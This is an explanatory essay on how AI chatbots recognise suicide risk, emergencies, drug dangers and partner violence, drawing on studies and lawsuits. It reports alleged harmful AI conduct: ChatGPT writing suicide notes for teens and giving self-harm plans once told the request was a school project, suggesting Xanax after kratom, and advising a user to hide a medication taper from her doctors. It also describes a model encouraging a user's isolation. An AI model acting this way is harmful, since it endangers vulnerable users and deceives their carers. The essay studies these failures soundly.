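Preparations are stronger evidence when they make sense only if the user expects to be gone, such as writing letters for relatives to open later, listing passwords for a spouse, or finding a home for a dog the user could have kept. People who are terminally ill, are emigrating, or have just seen a solicitor about a will also do these things. Nobody in the invented example asked why the dog needed a new home. A natural question such as "Are you moving?" will often bring out the explanation, since people in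 these situations usually have no reason to hide it.

An assistant has much less to infer when a user asks for a suicide note. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, described how its researchers had posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. O'Brien and Ortutay report that, with little prompting, the researchers got it to write suicide letters to parents, siblings and friends. The only innocent explanation for such a request is that the letter is for fiction or some kind of study.

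### Changes over weeks

Peart and colleagues recount that an expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology separated acute warning signs from broader ones. Threatening suicide, looking for a way to do it, and talking or writing about death are acute and call for immediate help. Hopelessness, withdrawal, and changes in sleep or mood call for contact with a mental health professional.

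A reader can only see a change by knowing what the user was like before. Someone who writes at three in the morning may simply work nights and have always written at that hour. If they wrote at lunchtime for months and switched to three in the morning last week, their usual habits don't explain it, but something new in their life might. A baby or a run of exams can disrupt sleep, and messages may become short and flat because the user has switched from a laptop to a phone.

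The best evidence on how recent models handle gradual signs is an experiment that Peart and colleagues ran in June and July 2026. When the five cues came separately, GPT-5.5 rarely met the support workers' standard, but it at least gently suggested support in 71% of conversations. The support workers wanted something firmer in eight of the nine scenarios. Claude Opus 5 made at least a gentle suggestion in 99% of conversations, and Grok 4.3 in only 31%. Grok did not acknowledge any distress in 57% of conversations, compared with 1% when all five cues came together.

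Even the gentle suggestions do not clearly show that a model had noticed a pattern. The researchers graded the reply to the last message, which contained one of the five cues, so a model could have suggested support because of that remark alone. Their scenarios also contained no stated suicidal thoughts, so they do not directly retest the earlier experiments on suicide.

### A novel, a school project or a friend

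Novelists, students and worried friends ask about suicide every day, and most of them are who they say they are. A user's explanation is less convincing if it comes only after the assistant has refused. ChatGPT generally warned the researchers posing as 13-year-olds about risky activity, but once they said the request was for a presentation or a school project, it gave them detailed personal plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury.

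A request that doesn't fit its stated purpose is also informative. A writer needs to know what a character feels and what her sister notices afterwards, but rarely needs precise technical detail about the method. If the character also shares details with the user, such as a lost job or the same dog, the story may be about the user. This is still weak evidence, because authors often borrow from their own lives.

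When a user asks about a friend who may be suicidal, someone's life may be in danger whether the friend is a real person or the user. An assistant can therefore ask how the friend is doing now and explain how to help without deciding which is true. Krishnan's scale grades the risk to the writer, so it puts concern for a third party at the lowest level, and a system that relied on the score alone could overlook the friend.

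### When the user never states the thought

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a larger test of indirect language. They had a language model write first-person passages that expressed suicidal thoughts without naming them. The passages used patterns from psychological research, such as a weak sense of connection to life or a habit of treating one failure as total. In one example, a factory closes and the writer stares at a blank screen. Two people checked each passage, and the researchers kept 1,308 that both thought contained suicidal ideation.

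Eight models replied to the passages, and GPT-4 graded the replies. A reply counted as suitable if it avoided making the distress worse, offered more than general reassurance, and encouraged the user to seek support from other people. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave suitable replies to 86% of the passages, GPT-4o mini to 59% and Llama 3.1 70B to 36%.

These are scores for replies, so they don't directly measure detection. A model could recognize the danger, answer kindly and still fail by not mentioning a friend or a doctor. The test also included no passages from people who were sad but not suicidal, so it can't measure how many false alarms a model would raise. The invented user's notice about a dog is much subtler than the test passages, which were long and full of distress.

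In a second round, Li and colleagues told the models that the user had been expressing existential concerns and asked them to respond carefully. The researchers conclude that such warnings help, and harmful replies did become rarer for seven of the eight models. But the share of suitable replies fell for six of them, and for DeepSeek-R1 it dropped from 61% to 34%. This may be partly because the warning never mentioned suicide.

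In *Risk and Refusal*, a later paper, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on three sets of messages disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When they warned the models more clearly, by telling them that a message expressed suicidal ideation, the models engaged with the user more often, but their replies did not reliably become safer and sometimes became riskier. A company therefore can't assume that adding a good detector to a chatbot will be enough, because the chatbot must also respond safely when the detector flags a risk.

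Newer models seem better at picking up indirect cues. Peart and colleagues describe a study by Wei and colleagues in which simulated users mentioned purchases or travel plans that people in a particular culture might associate with suicide. GPT-4o mini mentioned the risk in 5.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%. That is a large improvement within one company's models, but more than half of GPT-5's replies still didn't mention the risk.

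The gap between explicit and implicit cues also appears in conversations with delusional users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) compared two versions of its scenarios, one in which simulated users spoke openly and one in which they were vague. The models' average score for offering safety interventions was 2.89 in the open version and 1.55 in the vague one.

### How much the surrounding messages help

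Wang and colleagues tested how much context matters. They collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Telegram groups about suicide, dated between January 2020 and June 2025. They used a list of 3,508 words and phrases that can signal suicide or despair to find suspicious messages, then gathered the conversation around each one. This produced 13,312 segments from 1,406 users, in six categories ranging from no risk to encouraging others to die. In 37.6% of the samples showing suicidal ideation, behavior or an attempt, the only signals were implicit, such as slang, metaphors or words that sound like other words.

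The researchers then had more than 40 models classify the segments. In one condition, a model received the whole segment, and in the other it received only the suspicious message. Both conditions included a few worked examples. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, averaged across the six categories. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Whole segment | Suspicious message only |
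|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 77.3 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 67.9 |

In Wang and colleagues' results, many leading models scored about three to six points lower when given a single message without its context, while a few scored slightly higher, perhaps because the rest of a busy group chat had distracted them. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that losing context hurts performance universally.

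The drop is probably smaller than it would be in a private conversation with an assistant. The researchers chose each suspicious message because it contained a signal word, so a model that saw only that message still had the most informative part of the segment. The notice about the dog contains no signal word, so it would not have been included. The segments also cover about an hour at most, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can connect remarks made weeks apart.

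In a further test, eight models read only the first part of each segment. They could dismiss harmless conversations after reading 30% of each one, but they recognized many suicide attempts only near the end. Some of this delay arises because the researchers extended each segment in both directions from the suspicious message, so that message may not have appeared in the first 30%. Still, an assistant in a live conversation has the same problem, because it has to reply before it has seen the rest.

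### How evidence gets lost

Some evidence never reaches the model. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and anything outside it has no effect on the reply. The oldest Llama model in the bridge experiment had such a small window that Moore and colleagues could not give it their longer therapy transcripts. Newer models can read far more, so they are more likely to lack earlier conversations than to run out of room in the current one. If a user discloses a suicide plan on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday, a model without memory of past chats has no access to the disclosure.

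A moderation service scores one message at a time, as Krishnan and colleagues point out, so it can miss evidence in earlier messages even when the company has stored them. OpenAI's service was good at separating posts at the two more severe levels from those at the two milder levels, with an F1 score of 0.860 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.395 when it had to sort posts into all four levels, largely because it put too many in the most severe one. Including a psychiatrist's definitions in the instructions helped general language models reach 0.562, but definitions can't replace earlier messages that a system hasn't received.

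Models can also overlook evidence they have been given. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted a statement, with or without suicidal ideation, into real therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns. The models flagged the ideation less reliably the later the statement came. They still had access to the statement, so a larger memory would not have helped.

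Moore and colleagues found instead that placing their prompts after real therapy transcripts slightly improved the replies. They had matched each transcript to the symptom in the prompt, so the bridge question came after a conversation that already concerned suicidal thoughts. Earlier messages may help when they are about the danger and get in the way when they are about other things, as they are in most conversations with a general-purpose assistant.

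In another study, Liu and colleagues gave three assistants the same user messages in different arrangements. Peart and colleagues report that the assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when the messages came separately, 50.0% when they formed a five-turn conversation and 87.5% when a single prompt contained them all. The single prompt also told the assistants to consider every earlier statement, so some of the improvement may have come from that instruction, which would be easy to add.

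A model's own behavior can also get worse over a long conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that concerning behavior increased as simulated conversations went on, although some chatbots recovered and others went wrong almost immediately. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which an isolated user confided in Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which gradually shifted from assistant to devoted companion. It encouraged the user's withdrawal from other people, which it should have treated as a warning sign, and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

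OpenAI acknowledged several of these problems in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on August 26, the day the Raines sued. It wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that went against its safeguards. OpenAI also said its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content they should have blocked. It was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then started another.

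OpenAI made the admission four months after Adam Raine died in April 2025, so it doesn't show what the company knew at the time of his death. OpenAI did write, however, that it had learned about the problem "over time".

### What OpenAI has changed since

The following week, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October the company updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. On OpenAI's tests about suicide, the share of replies meeting its standard rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental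 health conversations*. The company also reported reliability above 95% in longer, more difficult conversations.

The safety summaries of May 2026 deal with the loss of evidence between conversations. At the same time, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that build up within a conversation. It reports a 50% improvement in safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but again gives no starting rate. The share of safe replies could have risen from 60% to 90%, or only from 20% to 30%.

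OpenAI also graded the summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong summary can mislead the model in later conversations, where the user may not know why the assistant has become so careful.

GPT-5.5 did poorly in the experiment by Peart and colleagues, even though the experiment took place after these changes. OpenAI was working on acute danger, while the experiment contained no stated crisis and left out ChatGPT's memory and other safeguards. Both sets of results could be right if ChatGPT has become better at connecting a suicidal remark with a later request, but the underlying model still gives too little weight to bad sleep and withdrawal. Until day 19, the invented user's messages mostly contain signs like these.

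Other tests also suggest that the better models have improved at exploring risk when a conversation is openly about mental health. *K-Bench* (2026) found that the leading models consistently assessed several kinds of risk, while weaker ones often failed to explore them.

### What a clinician can see

A psychiatrist meeting a patient in person can see that he has been crying or smell alcohol on his breath. She can ask whether he is thinking of suicide and notice how long he takes to say no. She may also have his records and his wife's phone number. A typed conversation doesn't carry tone of voice, so an AI assistant can't hear how a user says "I'm fine."

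Clinicians ask about suicide without waiting for patients to raise it, partly because patients often leave things out. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations with British family doctors in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. In the US, the body that accredits healthcare organizations requires mental health services to screen everyone aged 12 or over for suicidal ideation.

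A chat also contains things a clinician would miss. A therapist might see a patient for an hour a week, while an assistant may have the user's exact words from the middle of the night and from weeks of ordinary tasks. The openness some patients show with computer questionnaires may extend to conversations. In another study that Peart and colleagues describe, people who thought a virtual interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things, and showed sadness more intensely, than people who thought a human was operating it.

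Some experiments give clinicians and models the same written cases, which removes the clinician's advantage of being in the room. Elbarbary and colleagues describe one about military veterans in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most urgent cases too low and the least urgent too high, compared with mental health professionals. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. In another study, GPT-4 estimated the chance of a suicide attempt about as professionals did but overestimated suicidal ideation. These models are old, and the professionals they were compared with may have misjudged some cases. But the study of veterans suggests that part of the gap between models and professionals at the time was in judgement, since both had the same text.

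Seeing a person face to face does not guarantee an accurate judgement of suicide risk either. Of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact, according to an analysis that Peart and colleagues cite. Many had known risk factors, such as earlier self-harm. Some of those judgements may have been correct at the time, and an assistant the person kept using might have had newer evidence than the clinic did.

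## Dangers other than suicide

Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together, or whether chest pain can wait until Monday, nearly always wants to live. They have little reason to hide the facts and will probably answer a follow-up question honestly. The assistant also has less to infer about the person's state of mind. It can use pharmacology to judge whether two sedatives can stop someone's breathing, and a warning about them is correct even if the user takes both and survives.

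Such a warning also does little harm if it proves unnecessary. Telling someone that a symptom needs a doctor today may cause some worry and a wasted trip, which is minor compared with an unnecessary visit from the police. An assistant can therefore reasonably warn about these dangers on weaker evidence.

### Emergencies that sound like minor complaints

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Nurses on telephone advice lines do it without seeing the patient, so they are a fairer comparison for an assistant than a doctor who can examine the patient. Under-triage sends a patient to less urgent care than they need, and over-triage sends them to more urgent care than they need.

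OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi, Hugo and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 replies. Three physicians independently rated how urgent the cases were. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than needed in 52% of the true emergencies and more urgent care than needed in 65% of the non-urgent cases, but did well on those in between. A tool that told almost everyone to see a doctor within a day or two would produce roughly the same pattern.

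The tool recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, which tend to have well-known signs. It missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and of approaching respiratory failure. DHInsights reports that in one of the breathing cases, ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation and then advised the patient to wait. It gave the wrong advice despite inferring the danger correctly, much as GPT-4o did when it expressed sympathy and then named a bridge.

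The tool was also much more likely to shift towards less urgent care when a case description played down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 10% of replies would have shifted anyway, for example, the share would rise to about 57%. This weakness matters a great deal because people often describe emergencies as minor complaints, and a good triage nurse asks another question when a patient says "it's probably nothing."

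The 52% comes from a stress test, so it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in ordinary use. The researchers reused each case 16 times, so a few difficult cases could account for many of the errors. They tested ChatGPT as it was in early 2026, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Written cases leave out a hard part of triage, getting the facts from the patient. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this with 1,298 participants in the UK. When the researchers gave medical scenarios directly to three language models, the models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who consulted the same models about the scenarios chose it less than 44.2% of the time, no better than a control group without them. The models are now old, but newer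 ones also depend on what users tell them. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the real test is triage in practice, where he thinks clinicians still do better.

### Five weeks in a recliner

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026 after nearly dying of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had a dizzy spell on June 4, 2025 and gave ChatGPT his blood pressure readings. Four days later he became so dizzy that he had to abandon a sermon. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. He then took leave and spent most of his time in a recliner.

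On June 10 he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his chair, and it allegedly explained how to scoot across the floor without telling him to get medical help. It diagnosed a disorder of the nervous system, praised him for resting, and later suggested that his condition would not be serious until he had at least eight to ten more episodes. Hours before the embolism on July 13, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT allegedly attributed to his long-standing gut and pelvic problems. His doctors concluded that the clots came from lack of movement, and that smaller ones might have caused the earlier dizziness.

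On June 10, a man in his fifties could not stand without feeling faint, two days after a similar spell had stopped him preaching. That was enough reason for a doctor to see him the same day, and a triage nurse would not have needed to diagnose a clot to know it. By July, a nurse with the whole history would also have known that he had hardly moved for weeks. Long immobility is a well-known cause of clots in the deep veins of the legs and pelvis, so his groin tenderness should have led to questions about swelling, breathlessness and chest pain.

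OpenAI can point out that emergency staff had found Winters stable and that groin tenderness fits his earlier diagnosis of chronic prostatitis. This is a fair defense of what ChatGPT wrote on June 8, but a weaker one for the following weeks, because the emergency staff saw him once, while ChatGPT allegedly received reports throughout. Winters even told it that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, a judgment that didn't require a diagnosis either.

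Winters's wife is a registered nurse. When he told ChatGPT that he had been unable to explain his condition to her, it allegedly answered that this made "perfect sense" because even doctors misunderstood such problems. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, but this does not address Winters's complaint that it discouraged him from seeing one.

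### A dangerous combination

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student at the University of California, Merced, died on May 31, 2025 after combining alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. His parents sued OpenAI a year later. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports their allegation that he had been asking ChatGPT about drug combinations since January 2024, often with the words "will I be ok if", which people ask when they are worried about being harmed.

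ChatGPT still refused such questions in April 2024. The parents allege that it gave increasingly specific answers after OpenAI launched GPT-4o the following month, and that its memory recorded a "severe" substance use disorder. In their conversation on the day he died, ChatGPT warned him that mixing certain sedatives was "how people stop breathing", but then allegedly suggested Xanax for the nausea he felt after taking kratom. It did not recommend medical help as his condition worsened and he had blurred vision and hiccups, which can indicate shallow breathing.

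His parents' lawyers and the press give different accounts of how ChatGPT came to offer the dosage advice. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* calls the advice unprompted, whereas Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that Nelson first asked whether Xanax might help, and that ChatGPT called the mixture risky but never said it could be deadly. The discrepancy may affect how a jury divides the blame, but it matters little to what ChatGPT should have inferred, since either way it had the information about which substances were involved.

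Any pharmacist knows that alcohol, Xanax and opioid-like drugs can each slow breathing and are more dangerous together. A pharmacist would tell a customer who had already taken two of them not to add the third to settle his stomach, and would tell him to call an ambulance once he described new symptoms. Hiccups alone mean very little, but after that mixture they are a reason to worry about his breathing.

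The parents also allege that GPT-4o's context window was too small to hold earlier warnings. This might explain why the advice changed over months, but it is a less convincing explanation for a contradiction within one conversation. The model should also have been able to infer the danger again from the drugs' names alone.

There is a reasonable case for answering questions about drugs. Many people will take them regardless, and a refusal may send them to a worse source. In its published rules for its models, which the parents criticize, OpenAI told ChatGPT to "inform" people on such topics and not to influence them. But if a combination of drugs can kill, that is the most important information about it, and an answer can include it without lecturing. OpenAI responded that Nelson had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that the company has since strengthened the assistant's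 responses in acute situations (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*).

### Stopping a medicine

Stopping a medicine can also be dangerous. Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after reducing her dose of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures. The cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that ChatGPT helped her cut the dose towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the dose (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and advised her to hide the change from her doctors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*).

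If these allegations are true, the danger was explicit. Reducing an anti-seizure medicine can bring seizures back, and poorly controlled convulsive seizures are a leading risk factor for this kind of death. A pharmacist who heard about the plan would ask whether the user's neurologist had set the schedule, because someone following a doctor's instructions might type the same words as someone reducing the dose on her own. If the user is also hiding the change, the pharmacist can conclude that she is doing it on her own.

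Adults may refuse a medicine, and people have good reasons for wanting to stop one, such as side effects or cost. Respect for that choice is a reason to tell them what could happen, because they can't weigh a risk that nobody has explained. Wan had many chances to hear about the risk, since she sent ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week on average in 2025.

### What the law expects of a pharmacist

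Pharmacists are the closest human comparison in these drug cases. They answer questions from people they may barely know, and they can compare a new drug with a stored record. American courts traditionally required them to fill prescriptions accurately but not to warn customers about side effects, since that was the doctor's job. In *McKee v. American Home Products* (1989), the Washington Supreme Court found that pharmacists had no general duty to warn a woman who had taken a prescribed appetite suppressant for ten years.

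Some courts have since recognized a narrower duty that depends on what the pharmacy knows about the customer. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacy gave a customer a painkiller even though it had a record of drug allergies that made the painkiller unsafe for her. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy that has a patient's allergy information and knows that a drug is contraindicated for that patient must warn the patient or the doctor. The Nevada Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Klasch v. Walgreen Co.* (2011), where a customer with a recorded allergy to sulfa drugs died after taking one.

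*Correa v. Schoeck* (2018) is a closer parallel to Wan's case. Yarushka Rivera, who was 19, could not get her anti-seizure medicine because her insurer required a form from her doctor. She died after a seizure. Her family alleged that the pharmacy had promised to contact the doctor but never did. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the pharmacy had a limited duty to take reasonable steps to tell both the patient and the doctor that the form was needed. A month earlier, in Nguyen's case, the same court had required much more knowledge before a university had a duty to act.

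A 1990 federal law also made states require pharmacists to check Medicaid prescriptions for problems such as drug interactions and to offer patients advice. Most states extended these rules to other patients.

The duty to warn in *Happel* resembles a reason-to-know rule, and a chatbot's memory can serve the same function as the allergy record. If ChatGPT had stored Nelson's substance use disorder, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that he looked like any other user asking about nausea. These cases don't bind OpenAI, which is not a licensed pharmacy and dispensed nothing. Still, a pharmacist who recommends a dangerous drug does more to cause the harm than one who fails to mention the danger, and the parents allege that ChatGPT recommended the drug.

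### The warnings nobody reads

If an assistant warns about everything, people may stop reading its warnings. Doctors have had this problem for decades with software that flags dangerous prescriptions. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of the alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible, since the alert was often irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who has dismissed twenty irrelevant alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

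*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One displayed the alerts differently according to severity, and its clinicians accepted 29% of them, compared with 10% at the hospital that displayed them all alike. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%. The 100% is weaker evidence for tiering than it appears, because the first hospital's software did not let clinicians proceed with the most dangerous combinations. But clinicians there also accepted more of the moderately severe alerts, which they could override, than clinicians at the other hospital did.

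Alert fatigue therefore counts much more against routine disclaimers than against rare, specific warnings. In October 2024, ChatGPT ended an answer to Winters about a numb thigh by advising him to consult a healthcare provider. Readers soon learn to skip such sentences. A warning that a doctor should rule out a clot that day, because he had barely moved for a month and his groin was newly tender, would have been much harder to skip. ChatGPT Health's over-triage of non-urgent cases is harmful for the same reason, since a user it has sent to the doctor over a trivial complaint may not believe it the next time.

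### When the danger is a partner

The Danger Assessment is the nearest thing to a drug interaction table for violence by a partner. The nursing researcher Jacquelyn Campbell developed it in the 1980s and later revised it. An abused woman marks the past year's incidents on a calendar, then answers 20 yes-or-no questions. Some cover whether the violence is getting worse, whether she has left her partner in the past year, and whether he has a gun, has choked her, has threatened to kill her, or has used a weapon on her or threatened her with one. Others cover forced sex, stalking, beatings during pregnancy, a child in the home who isn't his, and his violent jealousy, control over her daily life, unemployment, and drug and alcohol use.

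*Risk factors for femicide in abusive relationships* (Campbell, Webster and colleagues, 2003) compared 220 women killed by partners in 11 American cities with 343 abused women who were still alive. The abuser's access to a gun raised the odds of a killing roughly fivefold. Separation also raised the odds, particularly if the abuser had been highly controlling. A later analysis, *Non-fatal strangulation is an important risk factor for homicide of women* (Glass, Laughon and colleagues, 2008), found that the odds were about seven times as high if a partner had previously strangled the woman.

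Campbell, Webster and Glass (2009) tested the revised questionnaire on 194 women whose partners had tried to kill them and the 343 abused women from the earlier study. Its area under the curve was about 0.90, far better than the clinicians' 0.67 for suicide attempts within a month. But attempted killings are much rarer among abused women generally than in this sample, so most women with high scores will not be killed. For repeat assaults of any kind, Messing and Thaller (2013) found an average of only about 0.62 across several studies.

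An assistant can use the factors without calculating a score. Suppose a user asks for help making a text to her former partner sound calmer, and mentions that she moved out last month, that he waits outside her work, and that he once grabbed her by the throat. A domestic violence advocate would recognize a serious danger from those details, even though the user asked only about the text's tone. Because the possible victim is the user, the assistant can warn her in its answer, whereas the therapists in *Tarasoff* would have had to break a patient's confidence to warn the victim.

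The warning is riskier than one about a drug, however. Her partner may read her phone, and advice to leave at once could be dangerous if she has no plan, because the risk that he will kill her rises around separation. She may also play down what he does, out of fear or affection.

### Severe eating disorders

A person with anorexia may not want the help that would keep them alive, even if they don't want to die. Arcelus, Mitchell and colleagues found that people with anorexia died at nearly six times the expected rate (*Mortality rates in patients with anorexia nervosa and other eating disorders*, 2011). About one in five of the deaths was by suicide, so an assistant can't treat anorexia and suicide as separate dangers.

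Weight alone is a poor guide to the danger of an eating disorder, because repeated vomiting or misuse of laxatives can upset the heart's rhythm in someone who doesn't look thin. A request for a low-calorie meal plan is ordinary, but a user who has also mentioned fainting, vomiting after meals and a racing heart is describing a medical emergency, and a nurse would want blood tests and a heart tracing that day. Unlike Nelson, this user may resent a warning and rephrase the question to avoid it, so the assistant can't count on honest answers.

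## The possible responses, and the harm each does when the alarm is false

The table lists what an assistant or its company can do about a suspected danger, from least to most intrusive. The mildest response is a warning, and a user who resents an unneeded one can close the chat. The most intrusive can end with the police taking a user to a hospital by mistake, which the user can't leave so easily. The table covers suicide, where most of the research is, though some of the responses also suit other dangers.

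| Response | Who can do it | Cost to someone who was not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly about suicide | Model | A moment of surprise or annoyance |
| Withholding means while continuing to talk | Model | A question without an answer |
| Offering a helpline | Model, or the company through a banner | An irrelevant message, and less attention to the next one |
| Helping to make a safety plan | Model, if the user cooperates | Very little, since the user can decline |
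| Human review | Company | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Telling a chosen contact or a parent | Company | A friend or relative hears something false or private |
| Calling emergency services | Company | Police at the door, and possibly detention in a hospital |

### Asking directly about suicide

Research has not borne out the common fear that asking someone about suicide will put the idea in their head. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and pooled eight that compared people who were asked about suicidal behavior or self-harm with people who were not. Asking had no statistically significant effect on suicidal behavior, self-harm or distress. An earlier meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), found no significant harm in 13 studies. The studies could have missed a small effect, and Polihronis and colleagues want more good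 trials before they consider the question settled.

It is less clear that asking helps by itself. *Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?* (Smith, 2023) summarizes a review in which screening, followed by various kinds of help, did not reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts. Attempts may even have increased, though the evidence was very limited. But in a trial at eight emergency departments, staff screened more adult patients and made safety plans with those at risk, and suicides and suicide-related visits fell by 43%, according to *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*. How much asking helps probably depends a great deal on what follows it.

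The people in these studies were mostly patients or research volunteers, who expect personal questions. Most of an assistant's users don't, but once the invented user has raised the subject on day 19, the assistant can reasonably ask whether the insurance question is about them. A novelist can answer in one word, though the question does more harm if the assistant repeats it every time the novelist opens the manuscript.

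### Withholding means while continuing to talk

Limiting access to lethal means is one of the better-supported ways to prevent suicide. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) left it out of their review, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, partly because the evidence was already robust. However, that evidence is about physical access, and a chatbot controls only what it tells people. A user it refuses may find the same facts with a search engine. But suicidal thoughts can pass quickly, so even a short delay may help.

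A mistaken refusal is usually a nuisance to a student or a crime writer, but it can be dangerous to someone with toothache who asks how much of a painkiller is safe, because they may guess the dose. A model can avoid this by giving the safety information and leaving out anything that would help a person to die.

An assistant can also keep talking after it has refused, which clinicians generally recommend. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested whether one model did so. They recruited 43 therapists and trainees in the US to play five fictional clients. Each client made seven statements, each introducing one risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The participants reworded the statements, sent them to OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from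 the Allen Institute for AI, and checked its 829 replies for five things clinicians look for, including empathy and an invitation to say more.

The model nearly always expressed empathy and told the client to seek support. But it invited the client to continue in only 14% of its replies, and the invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. By the seventh message, a client who mentioned past self-harm had an estimated 0.8% chance of receiving one, about a sixth of the chance at the start. Meanwhile the model became more likely to name the risk, so a failure to detect the danger doesn't explain the decline in invitations.

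Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to risk, which someone who has just confided in a chatbot could take as rejection. Their experiment can't quite establish the cause. Every message added a risk factor, so risk rose with the length of the conversation, and the researchers ran no equally long conversations about harmless subjects for comparison. The model may offer fewer invitations late in any conversation. Whatever the cause, clients get less encouragement to continue as they disclose more.

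### Offering a helpline

Crisis lines seem to help the people who use them. Sixteen of the 24 studies in Spahn's review covered support by phone or text, and nearly all found people less distressed or less suicidal afterwards. The exception was an online peer forum, where 12% of those surveyed felt worse. In a study of follow-up calls by American crisis centers, 79% of clients said the help had stopped them from killing themselves. Few of the studies had a control group, though, and people tend to call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway.

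Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues used death records going back to 1999 to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide after the 988 number launched in July 2022 (HealthDay, 2026). By the end of 2024, 35,529 had died by suicide, 11% fewer than the 39,901 projected, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026). The gap was 18.2% in the states where answered calls increased most and 10.6% in the states with low uptake.

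Deaths in the low-uptake states were also well below the projection, although calls had risen less there, so something besides 988 probably contributed. The difference between the two groups of states, about eight percentage points, may be a better estimate of the line's effect. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers could not say 988 was the sole cause. They also found smaller reductions among people over 65, who are less likely to call, and no similar change in England. They described England as having no comparable lifeline, but the Samaritans have run one there for decades. England did lack a new short number and the publicity that came with it.

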